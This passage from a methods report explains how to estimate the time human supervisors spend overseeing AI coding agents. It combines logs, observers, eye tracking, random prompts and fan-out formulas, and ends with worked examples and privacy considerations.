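Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That may go a little too far, because someone who reads a function twice in the same way makes eye jumps of the same length both times but may still find a mistake on the second reading. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't score how many of them participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. The label also included a prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants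 looked back and forth between the two. Part of the extra time may therefore come from comparing the code with this specification rather than from distrust of AI.

The participants' own accounts would have been a poor substitute for the tracker. In later interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. That is consistent with the gaze data, since people can apply the same criteria and still take longer, but a survey only about criteria would have missed the difference in time. Many participants also said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the data on eye jumps don't support this. One test manager reported paying little attention to AI-generated code unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the two files that contained some than on the two that didn't.

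Gaze is better evidence that someone didn't read something than that they did. If an agent printed a warning and the supervisor's eyes never reached that part of the screen, the supervisor almost certainly didn't read it there. If the supervisor looked at the warning for three seconds, they may have understood it or may have been thinking about something else. Gaze time can still be informative. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the time people spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of faults they found.

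Someone who looks away from the screen may still be paying attention. People often look out of the window to think, and someone can keep track of an agent by listening for its notification sound.

In the earlier example of an observed hour, oversight time was between 18 and 33 minutes, because the person faced the agent's window for 15 minutes without touching anything. If an eye tracker showed that they were looking at the agent's output for nine of those minutes, 27 minutes would be a reasonable estimate. It could still be too high if they were daydreaming while looking at the output, or too low if they were thinking about it while looking away.

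Eye trackers are harder to use in an ordinary office. Khojah and colleagues kept the lighting and screen brightness constant, calibrated the tracker for each person and tracked only the main screen. A supervisor may keep the agent on a second monitor or check it on a phone. An agent's output also scrolls, so the software has to record which text was on the screen at each moment. And people may read more carefully when they know a device is following their eyes. Tracking a few volunteers for several days makes more sense than putting a tracker on every desk. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the software could store only how many seconds they spend looking at each window.

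### Prompts at random moments

Prompts can detect thinking that an eye tracker misses. They work like the text messages to Dutch family doctors, but for background monitoring the message has to ask about attention as well as activity:

1. "Just before this message, were you thinking mainly about an agent's work, about other work, or about something else?"
2. "Were you looking at the agent's window?"

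People can oversee an agent by thinking about it without looking at it, and a camera can't record this. An observer might also count daydreaming as monitoring if the person is looking at the agent.

Suppose 20 supervisors receive eight prompts a day for five days and answer all 800. In 48 answers, or 6%, they were following an agent's work without doing anything visible. In an eight-hour day, that is about 29 minutes of background monitoring. The standard work sampling formula gives a margin of about eight minutes either way. The margin grows to almost 14 minutes if answers from the same person are as alike as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.05). The estimate is imprecise, but a company could still conclude from it that background monitoring takes closer to half an hour a day than two hours.

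A prompt that mentions the agent reminds people to look at it, so they may monitor more on days with prompts than on other days. The question should therefore be about the moment before the prompt, and any analysis of the agent's log for that day should leave out the few minutes after each prompt. A prompt can also interrupt a train of thought that takes much longer to recover than the ten seconds needed to answer.

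Missing answers are a bigger problem if they aren't random. A supervisor who is following a difficult run may ignore the message until the run is over, just as the Australian nurses in the earlier study may have waited until they were back at their desks. It helps to record response times and check whether late answers differ from quick ones. People may also be reluctant to admit that they were thinking about something else, so their manager shouldn't see individual answers.

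Prompts aren't a good way to measure readiness, because most people would probably say they could have responded quickly, even if the log shows that they didn't.

### A second task

Researchers can also measure how much attention a person has left over. Olsen and Goodrich call this free time and describe it as one of two ways to estimate how much attention a robot requires. Researchers usually give people a simple extra task and measure how much worse they do it while supervising.

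Suppose someone solves 40 short sums in ten minutes when doing nothing else, but only 30 while also monitoring an agent. Monitoring seems to have taken a quarter of their capacity, equivalent to two and a half minutes, even if they never touched the agent. This method doesn't require asking people what they were thinking about, and it includes any mental effort that slows down the sums.

The figure for a given agent depends on the choice of second task, since sums may interfere with reading code but hardly at all with listening for an alert. Someone who is only waiting for a notification may solve all 40 sums and appear completely free, even though they couldn't have left the room.

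People may also concentrate on the sums and neglect the agent. If they solved 40 sums but missed every mistake the agent made, their score would suggest that supervising it requires no attention, when in fact they had stopped supervising. The researchers therefore have to plant some mistakes and count the ones people catch. They should also let people practise the sums beforehand, because otherwise improvement during the session will hide some of the drop in score that supervising causes.

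This is feasible in a laboratory, but employers won't want their supervisors to do arithmetic all day. Email could serve as the second task instead, but the comparison needs weeks of data because some emails take longer than others. Suppose the developer usually answers 14 emails in 28 minutes, but answers only 12 in the same time while the agent runs. The agent may have taken four minutes of attention, but two long emails would have the same effect. The comparison also fails if people save their easiest emails for when an agent is running.

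### How many systems one person can keep running

A person who keeps five agents busy all day can't give any of them more than a fifth of the day on average. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), turned this idea into a way of estimating attention that nobody can observe directly. They studied people controlling several robots at once and proposed this formula:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

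Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after an instruction, until it stops or gets a new one. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with a robot each time. If the person is always busy, they finish with one robot per interaction time, and each robot then works for one activity time. The average number of robots at work is therefore activity time divided by interaction time.

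Activity time and fan-out are fairly easy to measure, so the formula is most useful the other way round:

interaction time = activity time / fan-out

If an agent stays useful for 30 minutes after each instruction, and one person keeps five of them working, each instruction takes about 30 / 5 = 6 minutes of the person's attention. The log may record only two minutes of typing per instruction. Over an eight-hour day, the person would give 80 instructions and the log would record 160 minutes of activity, a third of the time they spent.

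Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing which one needs help next, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what it should do now, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part when someone controls several robots. The four minutes missing from the log would be spent on the other three parts. Some of that time is background monitoring, but the amount can't be calculated from the formula.

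Fan-out here is the number of robots actually working at a given moment, not the number assigned to the person. By the earlier calculation for the export button, one developer could run two agents, but each would work only about half the time and spend the rest receiving the developer's attention or waiting for it. An agent worked for 21 minutes per task and took 20 minutes of attention, so the fan-out is 21 / 20, or about one. Putting 2 into the formula instead would give 10.5 minutes of attention per task, roughly half the correct figure.

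#### The maze experiments

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. Some robots stopped at every obstacle, some bounced off obstacles, and some planned a path around them, but all three kinds had the same controls. If the formula is right, smarter robots should raise fan-out without changing the time each interaction takes.

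That is roughly what happened. Average fan-out rose from 1.46 with the simplest robots to 5.11 with the smartest. The calculated interaction value stayed between 2.77 and 3.06, with no statistically significant difference. When a smaller display forced people to scroll, the value rose by 25% to 46%, as it should when the controls are worse.

Another test came closer to measuring the time monitoring takes. Changing the speed of the bouncing robots changed how many robots people could keep going. With the fastest robots, fan-out was 1.62 and the interaction value was 2.53. With the slowest, fan-out was 4.44 and the interaction value was 39% higher, at 3.51. Olsen and Wood think the increase comes from monitoring more robots and switching between them, which is plausible, though nobody measured the monitoring itself. The increase also means that six minutes per instruction with five agents doesn't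 imply six minutes per instruction with one.

They couldn't show that the calculated value was an exact time, so they call it "interaction effort", treat it as having no unit, and recommend it for comparing designs. The six minutes in the example should therefore be treated as a rough estimate.

Trust also affects how long people leave a system alone. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could be left alone by placing it at a random spot in the maze and timing how long it kept going. The times were far longer than in actual use, where people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. People may check every 20 minutes on an agent that can run for two hours, so activity time has to come from records of real use and not from the developer's claims.

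#### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that the person is always attending to the systems. If someone with five working agents spends a third of the day reading the news, each instruction takes four minutes of attention, not the six the formula gives. Olsen and Wood had this problem in their early trials, where some paid students made little effort and ran fewer robots than they easily could have. They introduced the races and prizes to fix it.

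A shortage of work has the same effect. If there are only three tasks to hand out, the formula gives 30 / 3 = 10 minutes per instruction, even if the person has half the day free.

Agents also have to wait when several need attention at once. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes research on the average attention that robots demand from research on simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks at the operator. Agents can spend a lot of time waiting even when the average demand looks manageable.

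A standard queueing model shows how this affects the estimate. Suppose agents run for 30 minutes on average and need six minutes of attention each time, with both times varying at random.

| Agents assigned | Working, on average | Waiting for attention | Share of time the person is busy | Attention per instruction according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 47% | 12.8 minutes |
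| 5 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 72% | 8.4 minutes |
| 8 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 93% | 6.5 minutes |

The correct answer is six minutes in every row. With three agents, the formula gives more than twice that, because it counts the person's free time as attention. Its estimate is close only with eight agents, when more than two of them are waiting at any moment. Multiplying each estimate by the share of time the person is busy would correct it, but anyone who knew that share would already know how much attention the agents take.

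Olsen and Wood dealt with this by giving people many more robots than they could handle. A company could do the same for a day or two to get an estimate, but it would be a bad way to run a team. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Overloaded supervisors may also cut their checks short, which would lower the formula's estimate of how much attention the agents need.

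The tasks should also be independent, an assumption Crandall and Cummings (2007) state in their work on teams of robots. Coding agents often break this assumption, because one agent may change a file that another is using. The person then has to think about both agents at once, and the time can't be neatly divided between them.

### Watching monitors in operating theatres

Anaesthetists spend a lot of time watching patients when no action is needed. If the patient's heart rate and oxygen level are fine, they may have no reason to touch anything for several minutes. Time-motion studies of their work could therefore show what share of a supervisor's day goes into watching, but only if observers record watching as its own category.

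Observational studies often don't record monitoring separately from other work. For *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks* (Compère, Besnier and colleagues, 2022), student nurse anaesthetists followed 54 French anaesthetists for 550 hours. Direct patient care took 58% of the time, but that category included talking with patients, performing procedures and monitoring machines, so the figure can't show how long anyone spent watching a screen.

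Compère and colleagues also describe a 1980s study in which anaesthetists spent 17% of their time directly observing patients. About 40% went on either watching the monitoring screens or tasks such as recording data and preparing equipment. Because the 40% combines watching screens with other tasks, the total time spent watching could have been anywhere from 17% to 57%, or roughly 80 minutes to four and a half hours of an eight-hour day. A study of AI supervisors that combines "monitoring" with "reviewing and correcting" in one category will have the same problem.

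The French anaesthetists were each responsible for two operating rooms. In the public hospitals, each room had its own nurse anaesthetist. In the private hospitals, one nurse covered both rooms, so the anaesthetist always had to be in one of them. Direct care took 78% of the anaesthetists' time in the private hospitals, compared with 53% in the university hospital and 48% in the general hospitals. An observer can record care only in the room where the anaesthetist is, so any thought the anaesthetist gives to the patient next door goes unrecorded, as do a developer's thoughts about a second agent.

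Recording simultaneous activities helps only if both are visible. In *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing*, Hölzing, Heilgenthal and colleagues (2026) observed 19 nurses in a German hospital over 30 sessions of about an hour and a half. The nurses did a second task in parallel for 8.5% of the time, and most of these tasks involved communication. Under the study's definition, a nurse who talked to a colleague while preparing an infusion was multitasking, but one who listened to the patient's monitor while preparing it would have appeared to be doing only one task.

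The 8.5% is therefore best read as the share of visible multitasking, and total multitasking was probably higher. Hölzing and colleagues report substantial agreement between observers (kappa = 0.79), but they checked it only for main activities and interruptions. It's unclear whether two observers would have agreed about the parallel tasks, which are harder to spot.

### Remote assistance to driverless cars

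People who help driverless cars from a distance spend much of their working day on standby. When a car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for advice to a person at an assistance centre, but its own software normally keeps control of the driving. These workers' time on duty is easy to find out, but it can be much longer than the time they spend helping cars.

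In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered US Senator Edward Markey's questions about this work. Tesla reported shifts with 7.5 hours of "in-seat active work", during which staff watch a queue of help requests. May Mobility reported 6 hours and 55 minutes of "active working time", excluding breaks. Both figures measure time on duty, so a Tesla operator who received no requests all day would still be counted as doing 7.5 hours of active work.

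What staff do during quiet time also differs between companies. Waymo wrote that its staff don't continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests, so the time between requests is standby. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet and help when asked, so their quiet time may include background monitoring. An observer at either company might just see a person looking at a screen and not typing.

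Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much of their staff's time on duty goes into helping cars. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and some gave commercial secrecy as the reason, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Waymo has published enough data to calculate how much time assistance agents spend on duty per ride. Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 human agents were on duty at any given time and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people around the clock is 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes of duty per ride. In its reply to the senator, Waymo says that a contact typically lasts only seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

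The missing number is how many contacts there are:

| Assumed contacts per ride | Assumed length | Hours of contact per week | Share of time on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1,111 | 9% |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 6,667 | 57% |

Both rows fit everything Waymo has published. Dividing its fleet of 3,000 cars by 70 people gives about 43 cars per person, but this doesn't help much either, because some cars are parked at any given time and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential.

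Cruise, another robotaxi company, disclosed more in 2023. Its chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, wrote in a comment quoted by Gizmodo that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* cites a company spokesperson as saying there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

With 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, an assistant would spend 30% of their time on duty helping, or 2.4 hours out of eight. With 20 cars at 4%, it would be 80%, or 6.4 hours. The true figure may be lower, because a car could start a session before it needed help, and the assistant may have had little to do in some sessions.

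The rest of the time may have been useful as standby. The spokesperson also said staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, which would be impossible if everyone were always busy. An assistant who worked alone and spent half the time helping would be busy when about half of the requests arrived. A large group sharing requests can answer quickly with less spare time, but some people still have to be free. A company that lets AI agents wait ten minutes for an approval needs much less standby time than one that wants an answer in three seconds.

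Cruise's figures also show that an estimate based on the number of systems per person can be far off. Dividing an assistant's hour among 15 to 20 cars gives three to four minutes of attention per car, but help for 2% to 4% of the time is only 1.2 to 2.4 minutes per hour.

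## Combining the methods into one estimate

Estimates from logs, observers and questionnaires can be as inaccurate as an estimate based on the number of AI systems per person. But the three methods tend to go wrong in different ways, so each can help correct the others.

### The procedure

1. Fix the definition. Write down which activities count, in which tools, and whether the figure is per person, per day or per task. It's best to do this before collecting any data, because it will be tempting to change the definition if the total looks embarrassing.
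2. Log everyone over the same few weeks. Use one gap rule, put each person's sessions on one timeline, and count only events that a person caused.
3. Observe a calibration sample while the logs are running, so that each observed day has a logged total to compare it with. Choose people at random from among the light, medium and heavy users, not just those who volunteer.
4. Prompt everyone at random moments, to catch monitoring that an observer can't see.
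5. Ask a few questions at the end of tasks, mainly to find out about work that happened somewhere else.
6. Reconcile the results. Where two methods disagree, look for the cause before choosing between them.
7. Report a range, along with the uncorrected figures.

A company that can use only two methods should usually choose logs and observation. Logs show how oversight time varies across the whole staff, and observers can measure how much of that time the logs miss.

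### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, twenty people supervise coding agents. Over two weeks, their logs show an average of 60 minutes of oversight per eight-hour day. An observer follows six of them for two days each.

| Supervisor | Logged minutes per day | Observed minutes per day | Logged × 90/54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 83 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 100 |
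| E | 66 | 130 | 110 |
| F | 78 | 95 | 130 |
| Average | 54 | 90 | 90 |

The observer recorded 90 minutes for every 54 in the log. Applying the same ratio to all twenty people gives

corrected average = 60 × 90 / 54 = 100 minutes

This calculation divides one average by the other. Using the average of the six individual ratios instead would give 104 minutes here, but someone who logs very little could badly distort the estimate. For example, a person who logged two minutes and spent twenty would have a ratio of ten.

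The ratio also offers some protection if people review more while someone is watching. If being watched increases logged and observed time by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same. But if people only read more, without clicking more, only the observed time rises and the ratio changes.

The last column shows how badly the correction works for individuals. It gives F 130 minutes instead of 95. For the group average, the 95% margin is roughly

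margin = t × (60 / 54) × s / √n

where n is the number of people observed, s is the standard deviation of the differences between the last two columns (22.7 minutes), and t is 2.57 for six people. The margin is about 26 minutes, so the corrected average could be anywhere from 74 to 126. Observing twelve people with the same spread would reduce the margin to about 16 minutes.

Each of the twenty people also answers 20 random prompts. They report overseeing AI in 100 of the 400 answers (25%), which gives 0.25 × 480 = 120 minutes a day. The usual formula, which treats the answers as if they came from 400 different people, gives a margin of about 20 minutes. With 20 answers from each person and the ρ of 0.05 from earlier examples, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1.4, to about 28 minutes. The estimate therefore ranges from 92 to 148 minutes a day.

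The two estimates, 120 and 100 minutes, differ by 20 minutes, but this difference is less certain than either estimate. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(26² + 28²), or about 38 minutes, so the true difference could be anything from −18 to 58 minutes. The data therefore don't establish that supervisors do 20 minutes of monitoring that the observer can't see.

The margins of error are smaller if the company wants an estimate only for these twenty people in these two weeks. It observed six of the twenty and prompted all twenty equally often, so the margins fall to about 22 and 20 minutes. But the margin on the difference is still about 30 minutes, which is more than the difference itself.

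Even identical totals wouldn't rule out unseen monitoring. If people spent 30 minutes thinking about an agent during other work and another 30 daydreaming in front of its window, the missed monitoring and the daydreaming counted as monitoring would cancel out.

A better test is to have the observer write down what they see at the moment of each prompt and pair that note with the supervisor's answer. Suppose that in 17 of 400 pairs, the supervisor reported following an agent's work while the observer recorded something else. That is about 4% of an eight-hour day, or 20 minutes, with a margin of about 10 minutes (more if the answers come from only a few people). Collecting 400 pairs at one prompt an hour would take 50 days of observation, so the test is worth doing only if a decision depends on the result.

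Unanswered prompts add more uncertainty. If the supervisors had ignored another 40 prompts, the estimate could be anywhere from 109 minutes (if they were never overseeing AI at those moments) to 153 minutes (if they always were).

The company could reasonably report 100 to 120 minutes a day, with a plausible range of 75 to 150. A single average of 110 would look more precise but hide the fact that the two estimates measure slightly different things. The range is wide but still useful because it excludes the 60 minutes in the log. A manager who relied on the log alone would set aside 20 hours a day for work that probably takes the team 33 to 40.

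### Google's comparison of logs and diaries

Google did something similar in 2020, before AI agents were in use. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes a system called InSession that merges records from dozens of the company's tools. It groups actions into a session if they happen on the same day and within ten minutes of each other, and don't belong to different tasks. It counts only actions that a developer starts, not automatic jobs.

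To test the system, the researchers had 25 engineers each keep a diary for one day, then compared the diaries with the logs. They measured agreement with a score called PABAK, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

| Activity | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 |
| Reviewing code | 0.81 |
| Meetings (15 engineers) | 0.74 |
| Reading documentation | 0.70 |
| Coding | 0.69 |
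| Development work of any kind | 0.45 |

The researchers treated email and meetings as the benchmark because these are the simplest activities to measure. They judged the figures acceptable for reviewing, reading documentation and coding, but concluded that the broad measure of development time needed more work.

The score for reviewing is encouraging, but like kappa, it is a poor guide to how many minutes people spend reviewing. With a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the share of agreement minus 1, so 0.81 means that the log and the diary agreed about 90% of the time. If someone reviews code for 30 minutes in an eight-hour day and the log records none of it, the two still agree for about 94% of the day, which gives a score of 0.88.

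The researchers then reviewed by hand the three participants with the worst agreement for each activity. The four main causes of disagreement were tools that InSession didn't cover, meetings missing from the calendar data, multitasking, and tasks that people forgot to write down. Forgotten tasks are errors in the diary, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the log is wrong.

Google also improved its log by recording each time the code review window gained or lost focus, which needed no observer. The change captured about two more hours of review activity per engineer per week. Software for supervising agents could record the same events.

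*Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2023), a later project at the company, used runs of related actions to identify periods of focused work and checked the results against diaries and quarterly surveys. This approach would probably work better for measuring time spent reviewing than time spent silently monitoring, which produces no run of actions.

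### Recent studies that combine methods

Combining methods works best when they cover the same people over the same period, but in many studies they don't. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains programming software, half of whom used its AI assistant, and surveyed a separate group of 62 developers. In the logs, over time, AI users switched back to the programming window more often, by about 6.4 extra switches a month, while the others did so less often. In the survey, 53% said AI had not changed how often they switched context.

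This may not show that people fail to notice how their work changes, because the survey and the logs covered different people. The survey also asked about switching between tasks or trains of thought, whereas the logs counted switches between windows. Someone who copies an answer from a chatbot changes windows twice without changing tasks. The "non-users" in the logs were people who hadn't used JetBrains' own assistant, but they may well have used ChatGPT, the most common tool among the survey's respondents.

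In Hawaii, Harvey and colleagues also surveyed more people than their logs covered. The survey's one-hour answer steps were another difficulty, because many people could have saved as much time as the logs showed without changing their answer.

In its June 2026 report on how people use its models, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' usage. This design is better because researchers can compare what each person says with what that person does. The survey covered expectations and experiences of AI at work, not oversight time, but the same link could show whether people who report a lot of reviewing also have long sessions.

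*TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a study of well-being at work, collected background computer logs from 17 people and asked them to record how they were doing several times a day. They later rated the same things while watching video of moments from their day. A supervisor watching such a video could say whether they had been reading or daydreaming while the screen was still. Only nine of the 17 contributed video ratings, so a company shouldn't assume everyone will complete the most demanding part.

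Measuring the same people repeatedly can also be an advantage, because comparing people with themselves removes many of the differences between them. In the Singapore study of AI note-taking, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, each clinician worked both with and without the scribe. The saving in documentation time was statistically significant (p = 0.04) when the analysis accounted for which clinician handled each consultation, but not when it treated all 169 consultations as unrelated (p = 0.07).

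### When the methods disagree

Some disagreement is normal, and its direction suggests where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Log below observation | Work in other tools, or reading without clicks | Check which window was in front during the gaps |
| Log above observation | An open window nobody is using, or agent actions counted as human | Check who or what caused each event |
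| Self-reports above both | Background monitoring, faulty memory, or a broader definition | Compare with random prompts and with the time agents were running |
| Prompts above observation | Thinking the observer can't see, or prompts that remind people to check | Record both at the same moment, and look for extra activity after each prompt |

In the worked example, the log misses 36 of the 90 observed minutes. Suppose the observer noted that people spent 20 of these minutes testing the agent's work in a browser, 12 reading silently and four talking with colleagues. The company could add the browser to the log and use a longer idle threshold for reading. If the log then captured 78 of the 90 minutes, the correction factor would fall from 1.67 to 1.15, and errors in the factor would probably matter less. An observer would still have to record the conversations. Work outside the system is a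 common problem in hospitals too, and Rule and colleagues found that 22 of the articles they reviewed mentioned it as a limitation.

Self-reports that exceed both the log and the observation are harder to interpret. Suppose the twenty supervisors' answers add up to 150 minutes a day. The supervisors may be including background monitoring that the observer missed, or misremembering. The first step is to check whether they counted time when they were only available.

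Random prompts can then help, because they require almost no memory. Monitoring would be the better explanation if a larger set of prompts also gave about 150 minutes, and faulty memory would be if it gave about 100. The 120 minutes in the example, with a margin of 28, don't show which explanation is better.

The agents' running time can help explain why self-reports exceed observed time. People can only monitor an agent while it runs, so any extra time from monitoring should increase with running time. If people report 50 minutes more than the observer records on days with five hours of running time, but only five minutes more on days with half an hour, monitoring is a plausible explanation. If the difference is about 50 minutes on both kinds of day, it probably comes from memory or from how people understood the question. This test isn't perfect, since people also think about an agent's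 work after it has finished.

Asking some people on the same day and others a week later tests memory more directly. If the later answers are much higher, the delay explains at least part of the difference.

### Review time as a target

Measurements of oversight can become unreliable once people have a reason to influence them. Amazon had an internal leaderboard, KiroRank, that ranked employees by their use of AI. According to *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company shut it down on 29 May 2026, after reports that employees were running agents on meaningless tasks to climb it. Amazon said that the leaderboard was a beta version that only some employees used, and that it discourages using such counts to measure developers' productivity. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

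Simpler measures of activity are just as easy to fake. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) reports that Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after reviewing allegations that they had simulated typing to look busy.

Review time would be even easier to inflate, because people only have to leave a window open. If a company required at least 60 seconds per approval, many approvals would probably take 61 or 62 seconds. A cluster just above the minimum would be a strong sign that people are waiting for the time to pass.

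Inflation of this kind also makes the old correction factor wrong. Suppose a new target leads everyone to leave windows open for an extra 30 minutes a day. The average log rises from 60 minutes to 90, and applying the old factor gives 150. If the observer repeats the calibration and still finds 90 minutes of oversight where the log now shows 84, the new factor is 90/84, and the corrected average is about 96 minutes. A company that didn't repeat the observation would report a 50% increase in oversight when none had occurred.

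The best protection is to keep individual review times out of targets and appraisals. Tracking results that are harder to fake also helps. Chan and colleagues suggest recording the defects in a sample of AI-generated work, when someone found each one, and what kind of human review the work had received. If review time doubles and just as many defects get through, the extra time probably isn't helping much.

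### Privacy and employment law

Measuring oversight means monitoring employees, and a badly designed programme can be illegal. In December 2024, the French data protection regulator fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. The company's software recorded inactivity whenever an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), and two cameras continuously recorded video and sound in work and recreation areas. The software also regularly took screenshots, and the company hadn't properly informed its staff, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of such fines.

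The inactivity rule resembles the idle thresholds that researchers apply to logs. Under it, a supervisor who spent 15 minutes carefully reading an agent's output would have counted as inactive. The regulator objected to a whole set of intrusive measures, so its decision doesn't make every idle threshold illegal. But the decision is a good reason to use thresholds only for group averages and never to record who was working.

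In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) requires employers to have a clear purpose and a lawful basis for monitoring, and to use the least intrusive means of achieving that purpose. Employers must tell workers what they are monitoring and why, keep only relevant information, and let workers see their own data on request. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to workers' rights, the employer must also assess its impact on data protection. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* notes that the data protection changes in a 2025 law are now in force, so a company should check the current rules before copying an older programme.

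The least intrusive way to measure oversight time will rarely include continuous screenshots of everyone. Software can store how many seconds each window was in front without storing its contents, and a few days of observation can supply the remaining information. Employers should be careful about relying on consent alone, because staff may not feel free to refuse.

Google's rules for InSession are a good model. The system doesn't collect what employees write, apart from things like file paths that the whole company can already see. It encrypts the data, records who accesses it and deletes individual records after three years. Google doesn't report anyone's figures without their consent, and doesn't use them in performance evaluations. These rules also make the data more accurate, because people have less reason to leave a window open when nobody will judge them by it.

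### New tools and missing people

A correction factor reflects the tools and working habits in use when it was measured. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers describe having agents check code for obvious mistakes before a person reviews it. Human review time might then fall, or the remaining problems might take longer to think through. Either could change the ratio of observed to logged minutes, so a company should repeat the calibration after any major change of tools.

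The same caution applies to factors borrowed from other people. Epoch AI estimated engineers' effort from proposed code changes. It notes that METR's validation doesn't carry over directly, because METR gave its model full transcripts, while Epoch AI gave its model only the changes and some details about them. Epoch AI also had no true figures for checking how it spread working hours across days.

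A sample that lacks heavy users can bias the result on its own. Heavy users are often the busiest people and, as METR's second trial suggests, may be the least willing to join a study. In the worked example, the six observed supervisors logged 54 minutes, compared with 60 for the whole group, which could mean that heavy users are missing from the sample.

Suppose two of the twenty people log 180 minutes a day each and declined to be observed. The other 18 then log an average of about 47 minutes each, or 78 after correction. If the two heavy users type constantly and the log captures all their oversight time, the group average is 88 minutes a day. If they mostly read and spend 450 minutes a day on oversight, it is 115. These two people can therefore change the result by 27 minutes, about as much as the whole margin from the calibration sample. Observing each of them for even one day would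 improve the estimate more than observing the six people in the calibration sample for another week.

Anthropic excluded respondents with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise. That was sensible for linking answers to patterns of use, but an average oversight time calculated the same way would probably be too high for the whole workforce because it would leave out light users.

### What a published figure should state

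- The definition of oversight time, including whether it covers preparing instructions, background monitoring and standby.
- The unit, such as minutes per person per working day or per finished task.
- How many people the figure covers, how the researchers chose them, and how many declined, with heavy users shown separately.
- The dates, the AI tools, and how many agents people usually ran at once.
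- Which tools the log covered, the idle threshold, what happened to longer gaps, and how the analyst counted overlapping sessions.
- The size of the calibration sample, its average logged and observed minutes, and how well the observers agreed.
- The number of random prompts sent and answered, and the exact question.
- The wording of any survey questions, with guesses about time without AI kept apart from measured minutes.
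- The uncorrected average, the corrected one, and a range that allows for repeated measurements of the same people.
- Whether people knew about the measurement, and whether their pay, appraisal or targets depended on it.
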